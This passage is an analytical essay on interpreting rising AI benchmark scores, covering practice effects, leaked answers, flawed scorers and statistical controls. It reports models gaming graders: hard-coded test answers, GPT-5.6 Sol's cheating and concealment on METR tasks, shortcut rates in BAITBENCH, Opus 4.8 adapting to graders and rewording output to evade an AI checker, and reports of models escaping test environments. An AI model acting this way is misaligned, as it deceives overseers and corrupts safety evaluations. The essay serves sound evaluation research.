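They then trained every model on the same practice material and tested it again. The material was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematical problems with solutions for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and some that had been guessing made double-digit gains. The newer models' lead disappeared on both tests.

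Two further experiments support this explanation. The first gave practice to only some of the older models, which then pulled ahead of the rest by about as much as the newer models had. Giving all the models more practice closed that gap too. The second rewrote two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, as lettered multiple-choice questions. Newer models had no significant lead on the ordinary versions but a large one on the rewritten versions, although the content was the same. If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have been ahead on both.

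The result applies only to models with equal computing power. Newer models often have more, and additional computing power still raised scores after the adjustment. The estimates are also imprecise. In a separate analysis of the lead that remained after practice, the standard error for GSM8K was 3.2 points, so a real advantage of about 6 points is compatible with the data. For MMLU, the corresponding figure is under 2 points.

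The two tests also support different conclusions. On MMLU, the newer models' lead vanished in a cloze version even without extra practice, so much of that lead probably came from handling the multiple-choice format. The GSM8K practice, however, included 600,000 worked problems, which may well teach a model mathematics. Equal scores afterwards would then mean that the older models could learn what the newer ones had already learned. If the subject were hacking, a newer model that had already had such training would be more dangerous to release than an older one that hadn't.

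O'Brien and colleagues later used the same idea to check their own result. Filtering had removed some exam-style biology, so their filtered model might have scored badly because it was less used to such questions. They trained the unfiltered model and one with a milder filter on 98,764 additional multiple-choice documents, after screening out biological material.

| Score on the 868 questions | Before practice | After practice |
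|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 43.6% | 45.6% |
| Filtered model | 33.9% | 35.8% |
| Gap | 9.7 points | 9.8 points |

Both gained about two points and the gap stayed, which is good evidence that the filtered model knew less biology. The gains were probably small because both models had already trained on about 28.6 million instruction documents, many of them in exam-like formats. Current models have had a lot of such training too, so I would expect—

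on multiple-choice questions, at least—equal practice to change their scores only a little.

Practice can still raise scores on agent tasks considerably. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 2,852 worked examples of long tasks in a computer terminal. Its results improved by 14.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has similar tasks, and by more than 11% on AutomationBench and VitaBench, which test everyday productivity work. A gain that carries over to tasks that look different is less likely to come from familiarity with the format alone.

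Giving every model the same practice before a test is hard when the test covers dangerous skills. Outsiders can't train most leading models, and suitable practice material may not exist. For a weapons test, material close to the test would teach the model the dangerous skill. Harmless questions in the same format may be enough, however. The practice questions for MMLU also removed the newer models' lead on the rewritten versions of ARC and HellaSwag.

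### Eleven leaked answers

A model that comes across the answer to a question might have solved it anyway. Anthropic had a chance to check this in March 2026, when it corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a general test of web search. A better detection program had found solutions that the model reached in unintended ways.

In the set-up where several agents work together, the program flagged 11 problems. Anthropic added the leaks to its list of blocked pages and ran those problems again. The model still got 8 of the 11 right, and the three lost answers lowered the overall score only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%.

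Exposure to the answer therefore doesn't prove that the answer caused the success on these 8 problems. The failures on the other three don't prove that a leak caused the original successes there, because a model that solves a hard search problem once may fail the next time, with or without a leak. Rerunning some unflagged problems that the model had also got right would show how often this happens. If one in ten failed, we would expect about one failure among the 11 by chance. The rerun could also have missed a leak that was not yet on the list.

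With a single agent, the program flagged three problems, and Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. This is cautious when a developer wants to avoid overstating its product's ability, but it would be the less cautious choice in a dangerous-capability evaluation because it assumes that the model lacks a skill it may have.

Memorised answers are much harder to check in this way. An evaluator can block a web page, but to remove an answer from a trained model, they would have to retrain it without the leaked text. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar for a whole subject by training models from scratch with and without text about it. The computing contract for training these 6.9-billion-parameter models came to $476,000. Repeating this for a leading model would cost far more.

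### A test with unpublished answers

The RNA task from Dyno Therapeutics avoids most of these problems. The measurements the model has to predict are unpublished, so it can't have memorised them or found them online. It also has no information about what the values mean, so it can't easily use the literature. There are no answer options to compare.

The results of the 57 human participants are a fixed baseline that doesn't change when models get more practice. Practice can still raise a model's score, since developers train models on many tasks that involve fitting a predictor to data. But the test is largely meant to measure the ability to make good predictions from data, so such a gain would mostly count as an improvement in the target skill.

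The better scores in the extended version, where Anthropic added eight graded reports and raised the time and token limits, are harder to interpret. The reports could have kept the model from repeating methods that had failed, or let it copy the best one. The grades also contain a little information about the hidden measurements, because each grade shows how well a set of predictions matched them.

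To separate the effect of the reports from that of the larger budget, Anthropic would have needed to test all four combinations. The scores below are invented.

| | No earlier reports | Eight earlier reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours, 1 million tokens | 50 | 52 |
| 24 hours, 2 million tokens | 68 | 70 |

An evaluator who ran only the first and last combinations would see a rise from 50 to 70. In this example, the reports account for 2 points of that rise and the larger budget for 18. If the two middle scores were swapped, the reports would account for 18 points and the budget for 2, but the published comparison would be the same.

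Comparing the model's result with the best of the eight earlier attempts would also help, because a model that did much better must have added something, whereas it may have matched that attempt by copying the method. Testing it on a second set of unpublished measurements would show whether what it took from the reports works on other data.

### Other controls

Few dangerous skills have unpublished measurements to test against, so evaluators mostly have to rely on weaker controls. Each control rules out only some of the ways that training towards the test can raise a score.

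| Control | Memorised questions | Answers found by search | Format practice | Cues in the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Parallel form | Yes, while it is new | Yes, while it is new | No | No |
| Paraphrased questions | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Overlap search | Partly | No | No | No |
| Date split | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Open-ended version | No | No | Partly | Yes |

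Private questions lose some of their value with repeated use, even if nobody leaks them. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, lists repeated queries to the same hidden test as one way information about it reaches a model. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 100 private questions, and each version has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. The best version will score about 59% on average, so reporting its score overstates its ability by about 9 points. Versions from a single training run resemble each other, so the real effect would usually be smaller.

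Keeping test questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for cues. Ho and Berg accept that some details of biological tests could help an attacker, but they found that developers also withhold details that seem harmless, so readers have to take the results on trust.

A **parallel form** is a fresh set of questions on the same skill at the same difficulty. Giving both models both forms allows a direct estimate of how much a rise in scores depends on the old questions. In this invented example, the old form has been public for two years.

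| | Old form | New form |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 38 |
| New model | 70 | 52 |

The old model's scores suggest that the new form is 2 points harder. The new model loses 18 points on it, so about 16 points of its 30-point rise depended on the old questions, and 14 points remain. This assumes that the old model hadn't memorised any of the old questions.

Writing a good parallel form is difficult. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether agents learn from experience with business tasks, describes a related problem in choosing practice tasks. If the practice tasks demonstrate the procedure needed in the test, an improvement may come from reusing a template. If they have nothing in common with the test, a lack of improvement is weak evidence about the agent's ability to learn. The benchmark therefore spreads simple rules over five practice tasks and combines them in new ways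 in five test tasks. A parallel form that only changes the names and numbers in the old questions has the first problem, because a higher score may still come from reusing a template.

Paraphrasing existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. If a model does much worse when the questions are reworded and the options reordered, it had probably learned the original wording. A stable score is weaker evidence that it hadn't memorised the test, because it may recognise a reworded question and recall the answer. Rewording can also make a question clearer or more confusing, so an older model should take both versions too, to help show whether the difficulty changed.

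**An overlap search** looks for the test's text in the training data. Usually only the developer can run one, and a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out exposure. *BAITBENCH* cites findings that paraphrased test questions get past a search for matching strings, and that answers can arrive through other datasets derived from the test. When the search finds copies, evaluators can compare scores on the copied questions with scores on the rest. But questions that circulate widely may also be easier, and the BrowseComp rerun showed that a model may not need the copy to answer correctly.

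**A date split** uses only questions published after the model's training data ends. O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3 in their choices-only check because its reported cutoff is December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024. It still had the best score of the three models without seeing the questions, so memorising the published test is unlikely to explain its score. For Mythos 5.1, with a cutoff of June 2026, a test published before that summer would not qualify. That leaves evaluators few questions to choose from, and the new ones may differ in difficulty from those that earlier models took. A date split also does not help if the model can search the web during the test.

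**An open-ended version** removes the answer options and the cues they contain. The model has to produce the answer itself, which is closer to what an attacker would need from it. But someone has to mark the answers, so writing quality can affect the score again. Questions answered by a single number or name avoid this because a program can check them, but few laboratory procedures can be reduced to an answer that short.

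## Weak scorers and models that exploit them

An automated scorer checks only the conditions written into it. A wrong result can meet those conditions by accident, and a model can also search for a way to meet them without doing the task.

### Two wrong functions that pass

Suppose the task is to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that century years must be divisible by 400. The scorer runs the function on 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2028, and passes it if all four results are right.

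One model writes a leap-year function that mistakenly omits the rule about centuries and only checks whether the year is divisible by 4. Another model opens the file with the test years and writes a function that returns "yes" for 2024 and 2028 and "no" for everything else. Both functions pass, although the first gets 1900 wrong and the second gets 2032 wrong.

Changing the scorer to catch one of these functions doesn't make it catch the other. If the evaluator adds 1900 to the test, the careless function fails, but the hard-coded one still passes because "no" happens to be right. If the evaluator adds 2032 instead, the hard-coded function fails and the careless one passes. And if the model can also read the new test years, it can add them to its list.

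A scorer can also reject good work, for instance if it expects "yes" and a correct function returns "true". All three errors fit into one equation:

pass rate = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × (a + h)

Here p is the share of tasks that the model can solve, and r is how often the scorer rejects a valid solution. Among the tasks that the model can't solve, a is the share that pass by accident and h is the share that pass because the model exploited a flaw. A model with p = 40%, r = 5%, a = 5% and h = 0 scores 41%. If its successor has the same skill but passes a fifth of the tasks it can't solve by exploiting flaws (h = 20%), the successor scores 53%.

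If r and a stay the same across models, they distort the level of the scores much more than the trend. The exploit rate h can easily grow as models get better at finding flaws, so it is the more natural benign explanation for a rise in scores. But r can also change if a new model approaches the task differently.

### A score of zero for a reasonable approach

This seems to have happened in Anthropic's DNA synthesis screening evaluation. In its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that the model passed for seven of ten pathogens, while the generally stronger Claude Mythos Preview had passed for none. Anthropic believes Mythos Preview scored low mainly because it chose a reasonable approach that the grading script wrongly penalised.

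The scores on the individual criteria make this plausible. Mythos Preview was ahead of Opus 4.8 on two of the five criteria, level on two, and far behind on one (0.088 against 0.457). A design has to meet all five, so a single faulty criterion can bring the total down to zero. Anthropic doesn't say which criterion caused the problem.

The rise from zero to seven did not reflect growing skill, but the same explanation means that the earlier zero offers no reassurance. The error did little practical harm because Anthropic did not rely on this test for its threshold decisions and already applied CB-1 protections to such models by default.

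Anthropic's later plan to retire the test seems right. The test can reject good designs and pass useless ones, so its scores give neither an upper nor a lower bound on the skill.

Anthropic had 780 Opus 4.8 transcripts checked for deliberate underperformance. In one, from a run on this test, a helpful-only version of the model faced a trade-off between two requirements and favoured the one it expected the grader to be able to check.

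### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, exploits became common enough to spoil METR's (2026) estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take humans between a few minutes and a day.

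To get from passes and failures to a horizon, METR fits a curve:

chance of success on a task of length t = logistic[ β × (log H − log t) ]

H is the horizon, since the chance is 50% when t = H, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested in its standard harness. In some runs, Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

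How evaluators treat such runs matters a lot, as this invented example shows. A model makes ten attempts at each of three task lengths. On one-hour tasks, nine attempts pass legitimately and one fails. On four-hour tasks, six pass legitimately, two fail and two cheat. On 16-hour tasks, two pass legitimately, two fail and six cheat.

| Treatment of cheating attempts (invented data) | Success at 1, 4 and 16 hours | Fitted horizon |
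|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 90%, 60%, 20% | 5.5 hours |
| Discard | 90%, 75%, 50% | 16 hours |
| Count as successes | 90%, 80%, 80% | about 2,000 hours |

If cheating counts as success, the model's success rate stays above 50% on every task in the set, and the horizon is extrapolated from a nearly flat curve far beyond the longest task. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves only four results on 16-hour tasks, two of them failures. If one of those failures had been a pass, the horizon would rise from 16 hours to about 120.

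The real estimates varied in the same way. Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) when cheating counted as failure, which is METR's usual rule. It was 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when those attempts were discarded, and over 270 hours when cheating counted as success.

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The highest estimate lies well beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks. The lowest estimate depends on METR having detected the cheating, and it counts every cheating attempt as a failure, although Sol may have been able to solve some of those tasks legitimately. METR also thinks prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat.

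Transformer places 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. Depending on the rule chosen, Sol therefore looks like either no progress or a jump of more than twentyfold. METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

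### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Nobody knew in advance where all the flaws in METR's tasks were, but *BAITBENCH*, from August 2026, plants its flaws deliberately. It gives agents three machine-learning tasks with made-up data tables. The agents try to get the best score on a public test, and a hidden test then shows whether their method works on new data.

The first task resembles predicting how much shoppers will spend. Each shopper appears four times in the training data and once in the public test. Spending depends partly on the listed features and partly on a personal quirk that the features don't capture. Averaging a shopper's earlier spending captures the quirk and gives an excellent public score, but it doesn't help on the hidden test, which has only new shoppers. The second task has no names, but each row of the public test has near-copies in the training data with the same answer.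 In the third, the answers are coin flips, so nobody can honestly do better than 50%.

Seven models each made 180 runs. The instructions in half of the runs warned against shortcuts, including leaks, duplicates and overlap between training and test entries. Two AI judges decided whether each submitted solution relied on a shortcut.

| Share of runs judged to rely on a shortcut | No warning | Warning |
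|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| **All** | **60.2%** | **54.0%** |

The rate averaged 57.1% over both conditions. It was 82.5% on the shopper-like task, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with coin flips. Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that recorded any, its rate was 46.8%.

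"Cheating" is too strong a word for some of this behaviour. A shop with returning customers would want a model that remembers them, and without the warning the agents weren't told that the hidden test would contain only new customers. The judges' instructions also covered ordinary optimisation that happened to produce a misleading score. The runs without a warning therefore mix cases like the careless leap-year function with cases like the hard-coded one. The 54.0% is better evidence that models take shortcuts against instructions, because the warning described these shortcuts.

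In 404 of the 681 runs that both judges flagged, the agent had named the shortcut or questioned its validity. In cases where agents took the shortcut both with and without the warning, the warning raised the rate at which they called the method invalid from 9.7% to 26.5%, but they still submitted it.

The judges saw the hidden-test scores, so the large gap between public and hidden scores in flagged runs doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. Human reviewers labelled a small set of mostly difficult cases, and each judge agreed with them on 19 of the 25 with clear labels. A third AI judge, from a model family that wasn't in the test, flagged 59.5% of all runs, which is close to the original figure.

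These rates apply to tasks with an easy shortcut in every run, and ordinary tests have fewer shortcuts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old test logs for cheating. In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that models had succeeded by exploiting the scorer in at least 0.2% of logs on a coding benchmark and 4.8% on a cyber benchmark. In the cyber cases, models produced the required effect on a practice server without using the flaw they were meant to exploit. Several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that a handful of badly built tasks caused much of the problem.

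### Reasoning about the grader

A model can also adapt its work to what it expects a grader to check, without touching the test's files. Anthropic looked for this in Opus 4.8's training and published three rates that are easy to confuse.

| What Anthropic looked for | Share of training episodes |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning about satisfying a grader in ways that depart from the task's intent | roughly 0.1% |
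| Internal signs of awareness of a grader, with no mention of grading in the prompt or the model's text | around 5% |
| Internal signs of adapting to the grader in order to game it | 0.5% |

In one training task, the instructions called for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. Opus 4.8 guessed that the grader's clock might be wrong and considered how to satisfy the grader anyway, rather than asking about the mistake.

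To look for the internal signs, Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions, applying it at 50 random points in each of tens of thousands of episodes. One AI classifier picked out descriptions about graders, and another judged whether the model was trying to exploit the grader.

Being aware of a grader isn't the same as gaming it, so 5% is better compared with 0.5% than with 0.1%, which would suggest that the model hides fifty times as much as it writes down. Even the 0.5% includes episodes in which the prompt itself mentioned grading. Anthropic thinks many of those cases may be fairly harmless. It doesn't trust the method to give precise rates, says that 5% could be an underestimate because it sampled so few points, and notes that averages over training may not describe the final model. It found no clear cases of similar written reasoning in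 the final Opus 4.8, and no increase in bad outward behaviour.

An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, objects that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. It adds that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. Anthropic had already asked Mythos Preview to review its assessment, and the review noted that no test specifically measured gaming of the training process. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable. Without them, we can't say how many points such reasoning adds to any test score.

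### Catching exploits and repairing the test

Most controls start from the transcript, which AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the log of an agent's instructions, commentary, tool calls and results. Reading transcripts shows how a model passed, but long runs produce too much text for people to read. CAISI therefore built a tool in which several AI models review each transcript, rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and give reasons. CAISI reported the detections whose confidence ratings averaged at least 5, and people checked the successful cases.

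CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much and then narrowing their instructions. The reviewers became more reliable when they had the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating.

Human checks matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs involve cheating, and an AI reviewer catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the legitimate runs. It flags 90 cheating runs and 198 legitimate ones, so fewer than a third of the flagged runs involve cheating. Some cheating will also go unnoticed, which is why CAISI presents its rates as lower bounds. A model may also try to mislead the reviewer. Anthropic reports that in one internal session, Opus 4.8 changed what it wrote so that an AI checker would no longer see signs of failed tests.

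A second scorer hidden from the model can catch exploits without anyone reading the transcript. In the leap-year task, it could test 200 other years, including several century years. If a model's pass rate is 80% on the visible tests and 55% on the hidden ones, about 25 points come from solutions that pass the visible tests but aren't general. The evaluator can't tell from the gap whether carelessness or exploitation caused it, so transcripts are still useful. The hidden scorer can also have flaws and, like private questions, it loses some value with repeated use.

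Evaluators can also remove shortcuts they know about by deleting files that reveal answers, fixing bugs and stopping the model from editing the tests. On one coding benchmark, CAISI saw models change the test files, but this never worked because the scorer restored them before marking. Failed attempts at cheating were much more common than successful ones. But restrictions can be too broad. CAISI's old rules for a cyber test banned looking up any additional information about a flaw, although human researchers would normally download the program's source code. The new rules allow that and ban only finding detailed analyses or ready-made exploits.

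After fixing a test or its scorer, the evaluator should get new scores for both old and new models. If only the scorer was wrong, rescoring the saved answers is enough, so Anthropic could check its explanation for Mythos Preview's zero by rescoring the same designs. If the model exploited the test environment, as with the leaked BrowseComp answers, the evaluator needs to run it again, because the old transcript doesn't show whether the model could have done the task properly. Rerunning METR's long tasks with the loopholes closed would provide data that rescoring can't.

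When a rerun is too expensive or nobody knows how to close the loophole, publishing the result under several scoring rules, as METR did, at least shows how much the score depends on the rule. CAISI suggests discarding violations by hand if they are rare, or having the scorer mark them as failures if they are common. That makes sense for a leaderboard, where a model shouldn't gain from breaking the rules. In a dangerous-capability evaluation it is the less cautious choice, as it is for leaked answers, so the strict score is better used as a low estimate, alongside a high estimate that counts the violations as successes.

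CAISI continued this work in 2026, seeking comments until the end of March on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft guide to automated benchmark tests.

### How benign is an exploit?

When a model exploits the scorer on a test of some other skill, the rise in its score is an artefact. A model that passes a biology test by tampering with the scorer hasn't shown that it knows any biology. But it may have shown that it can read unfamiliar software, find a weakness and use it against the wishes of the people in charge. Those abilities matter for cyber attacks and for models that work unsupervised, so it would be a mistake to call the rise benign and ignore them.

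On a cyber test, the skill used to game the scorer may be very close to the skill being tested. A model that crashes a practice server by crude means has disrupted it without showing that it can use the intended flaw. CAISI is right to fail the attempt if the test is about that flaw, but the same run would be a legitimate success on a test of whether a model can disrupt a server.

Many exploits take very little skill, though. Hard-coding the leap-year function requires only the ability to open a file, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, could exploit some of the loopholes in CAISI's cyber test. Evaluators could estimate how difficult an exploit is by checking which older models also found it, or by asking a security specialist how long it would take to find. An exploit that only the newest model finds is much more worrying than one that every model finds. CAISI warns that cheating may become a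 larger problem if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat.

Exploits are also evidence of what a model tends to do, which a capability score doesn't measure. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised the Hugging Face platform in July 2026. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and the incidents OpenAI had shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence.

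METR nevertheless found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such overt behaviour, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR would worry more if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A falling cheating rate can therefore mean that developers have fixed the tests, models have become more honest, or reviewers are missing more cheating. METR says that traditional testing before release can't rule out the last possibility without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

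## Separating several explanations at once

A newer model may write fuller answers than its predecessor, handle the tools better and have already seen some of the test questions. Evaluators then have to control for each of these when explaining a rise in score, and the share of the rise they attribute to each can depend on the order in which they apply the controls.

### The same gap in two orders

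In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, a model works with tools and submits a short written answer to each task, which a grader passes or fails. The old model scores 50 and the new one 70. The evaluators first match the length of the answers, and the gap falls from 20 points to 16. Keeping that control, they move both models to a common harness, and the gap falls to 11. Finally, they switch to a parallel form of the test, and the gap falls to 7.

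The number of points attributed to each explanation can depend on the order in which a team corrects for them. In the first order, writing accounts for 4 points of the rise, the harness for 5 and leaked tasks for 4. If another team started with the parallel form, then added the common harness and matched length last, its gaps after each step would be 13, 8 and 7.

| Control (invented case) | Points removed, length matching first | Points removed, parallel form first |
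|---|---|---|
| Length matching | 4 | 1 |
| Common harness | 5 | 5 |
| Parallel form | 4 | 7 |
| **Gap that remains** | **7** | **7** |

The shares differ because two of the artefacts interact. The new model has memorised long sample answers to a few of the old tasks. A word limit cuts those answers short, and a parallel form makes them useless, so either control removes the same 3 points. Each team attributes those 3 points to whichever control it applies first. The remaining 7 points don't depend on the order, because both teams end up testing the models under the same conditions.

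The Naptime results for GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows show the same effect in real data. The extra attempts account for 0.18 of the rise if we add them before changing the harness, and 0.29 if we add them afterwards.

The order of counting also matters when losses multiply. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, suggests that losses multiply when agent tests lose validity at successive stages, such as writing the tasks, simulating the user and marking the result. If three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, 42% is left. The 30% loss removes 30 points out of 100 if it is counted first, but only 18 if it is counted last. Caban offers the multiplication as a rule of thumb, not a proven law. Where it holds, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the order stops mattering.

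### Testing every combination

A factorial design tests both models under every combination of controls. Three controls, each on or off, give 2³ = 8 combinations, so the evaluators need 16 scores, eight per model. The table shows the gap between the two models' scores for each combination in the invented case.

| Gap between the models | Old tasks, any length | Old tasks, matched length | New tasks, any length | New tasks, matched length |
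|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own harness | 20 | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Common harness | 15 | 11 | 8 | 7 |

The common harness lowers scores by 5 points in every column, so it doesn't interact with the other controls. Length matching lowers them by 4 points on the old tasks but only 1 on the new ones, so its effect overlaps with that of switching to new tasks. Either team working alone would have missed this overlap.

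To get a single share for each control, evaluators can average over all the possible orders:

share of a control = average over all orders of (gap just before adding it − gap just after adding it)

The three controls can be applied in six orders. Length matching comes before the parallel form in three of them and removes 4 points each time. In the other three it removes 1 point, so it averages 2.5. The parallel form averages 5.5 points and the harness 5, so the three averages add up to the 13 points the controls remove together. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It splits the credit fairly, but the 3 points that either length matching or the parallel form can remove still can't be attributed to one artefact over the other. Evaluators should therefore also publish the ranges, 1 to 4 points for length matching and 4 to 7 for the parallel form.

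Chance alone can easily produce shares of this size. Suppose each score has a standard error of 2 points, which takes about six attempts at each of the 100 tasks. The gap between two models then has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the drop from one gap to the next has a standard error of 4 points, so the 4 points that the first team credited to length matching could well be noise.

The factorial design does better because every score helps to estimate every effect. Comparing the four gaps in the upper row with the four in the lower row estimates the harness's effect with a standard error of 2. The 3-point overlap is much harder to measure because its standard error is still 4. Reducing that to 1 would take 16 times the 9,600 attempts that the basic design already needs.

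Psychologists have used a similar crossed design since 1959, when Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring each of several traits by several methods. If two tests of different traits agree because they use the same method, some of the agreement is an artefact. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they examined what makes two benchmarks rank models in a similar order. Sharing a score format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they classified format only by whether an AI grader marked the benchmark, the effect of format grew to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

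This suggests caution when scores on two AI-graded tests rise together, even if one test is about biology and the other about hacking. But Desai and colleagues compared rankings of models, not rises in scores over time, and existing benchmarks don't cover every combination of concept and format. Some of the apparent effect of format could come from other features that AI-graded benchmarks share.

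### Harmless twins

Factorial designs only deal with artefacts that the evaluators have thought of. Harmless twins can also remove unknown ones. For each hazardous task, the evaluators write a harmless task with the same length, tools, answer format and marking. An artefact that raises scores on the hazardous tasks should then raise scores on the twins by about as much, and subtraction removes it:

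hazard-specific rise = (new − old on hazardous tasks) − (new − old on harmless twins)

Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences. Suppose the hazardous tasks in the invented case involve biology, and their twins use harmless microbiology. The evaluators published both sets at the same time, so both had the same chance to leak. The old model scores 50 on the hazardous tasks and 52 on the twins, while the new model scores 70 and 71. The hazard-specific rise is (70 − 50) − (71 − 52) = 20 − 19 = 1 point.

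The factorial design attributed only 13 of the 20 points to artefacts, so it would be a serious mistake to conclude that the rise was almost entirely benign. If artefacts also added 13 points to the twins, the other 6 points of the twins' rise came from better microbiology. Subtracting the twins' rise removes those 6 points along with the artefacts, even though better microbiology would help someone trying to make a weapon.

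The main flaw of the design is that the twins remove real skill along with artefacts, because most dangerous work uses ordinary skills such as planning experiments or debugging code. As *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out, the capability that lets a model tutor someone in chemistry can also facilitate harm. Twins that are closer to the hazardous tasks remove more of the artefacts, but also more of the real skill.

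Suppose a second set of twins uses the same tools and formats for bookkeeping, with no biology, and scores rise by 13 points. We can then split the 20-point rise into 13 points that all three sets share, 6 that only the two biology sets share (19 − 13) and 1 that is specific to the hazardous tasks. The relevant figure for a safety decision is 7 (6 + 1), not 1. In other cases, even the rise shared by all three sets might include real skill, because better reasoning helps with bookkeeping as well as with weapons.

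The formula also assumes that an artefact adds the same number of points to both sets. If the old model already passes 95% of the twins, its successor has little room to improve on them, and the hazard-specific rise will look too large. Refusals also distort the estimate because they mostly affect the hazardous set, so evaluators should use helpful-only versions of both models. The estimate combines four scores, so if each has a standard error of 2 points, the 95% interval for an estimated rise of 1 point runs from about −7 to 9.

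Benign twins of hazardous tasks are most useful when scores on the two sets diverge. If hazardous scores rise by 20 points and the twins' scores by 2, better writing or tool use is a poor explanation, though the hazardous tasks alone may have leaked. If both sets of scores rise together, the comparison can't show whether the cause is an artefact or a dangerous general skill.

### How closely hazard follows general capability

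Research on general capability shows why the shared part is likely to be large. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from overall progress. They standardised the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks and extracted the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that varies most across models. This component explained 70.8% of the variance. They used each model's value on it as a capability score, which they then correlated with the models' scores on safety benchmarks.

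Scores on many benchmarks promoted as measures of safety correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a test of how well models satisfy users, but it was negative, between −28% and −43%, for tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

The most important result for dangerous-capability evaluations came from WMDP, which Ren and colleagues scored in reverse so that less hazardous knowledge counted as safer. The reversed scores had correlations with general capability of −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity, meaning that more capable models usually had more hazardous knowledge. Subtracting general progress from the gains in hazardous knowledge would have left very little.

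Some of this correlation could still be an artefact of the multiple-choice format that WMDP shares with several of the capability benchmarks. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations compare different models at one time rather than successive generations.

Later work shows that such comparisons are unstable when they include few models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for the safety of AI agents. Across seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents appeared to be worse at declining to complete harmful tasks (a rank correlation of −0.64). Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. In a quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. If a developer's report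 compares seven of its own models, a correlation like this can easily result from which models were included.

Wang and colleagues also adjusted for general knowledge, measured by MMLU and by GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They ranked the models on each measure, removed the part of each ranking that knowledge predicted, and correlated what was left. AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, still correlated at 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97).

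That is reasonable evidence that AgentHarm measures something other than general knowledge. But AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well either by refusing or by being incompetent, and we can't infer from a change in the score how much the target skill has changed. When the aim is to measure danger, adjusting for knowledge has the same flaw as harmless twins, because knowledge is part of what makes a model dangerous.

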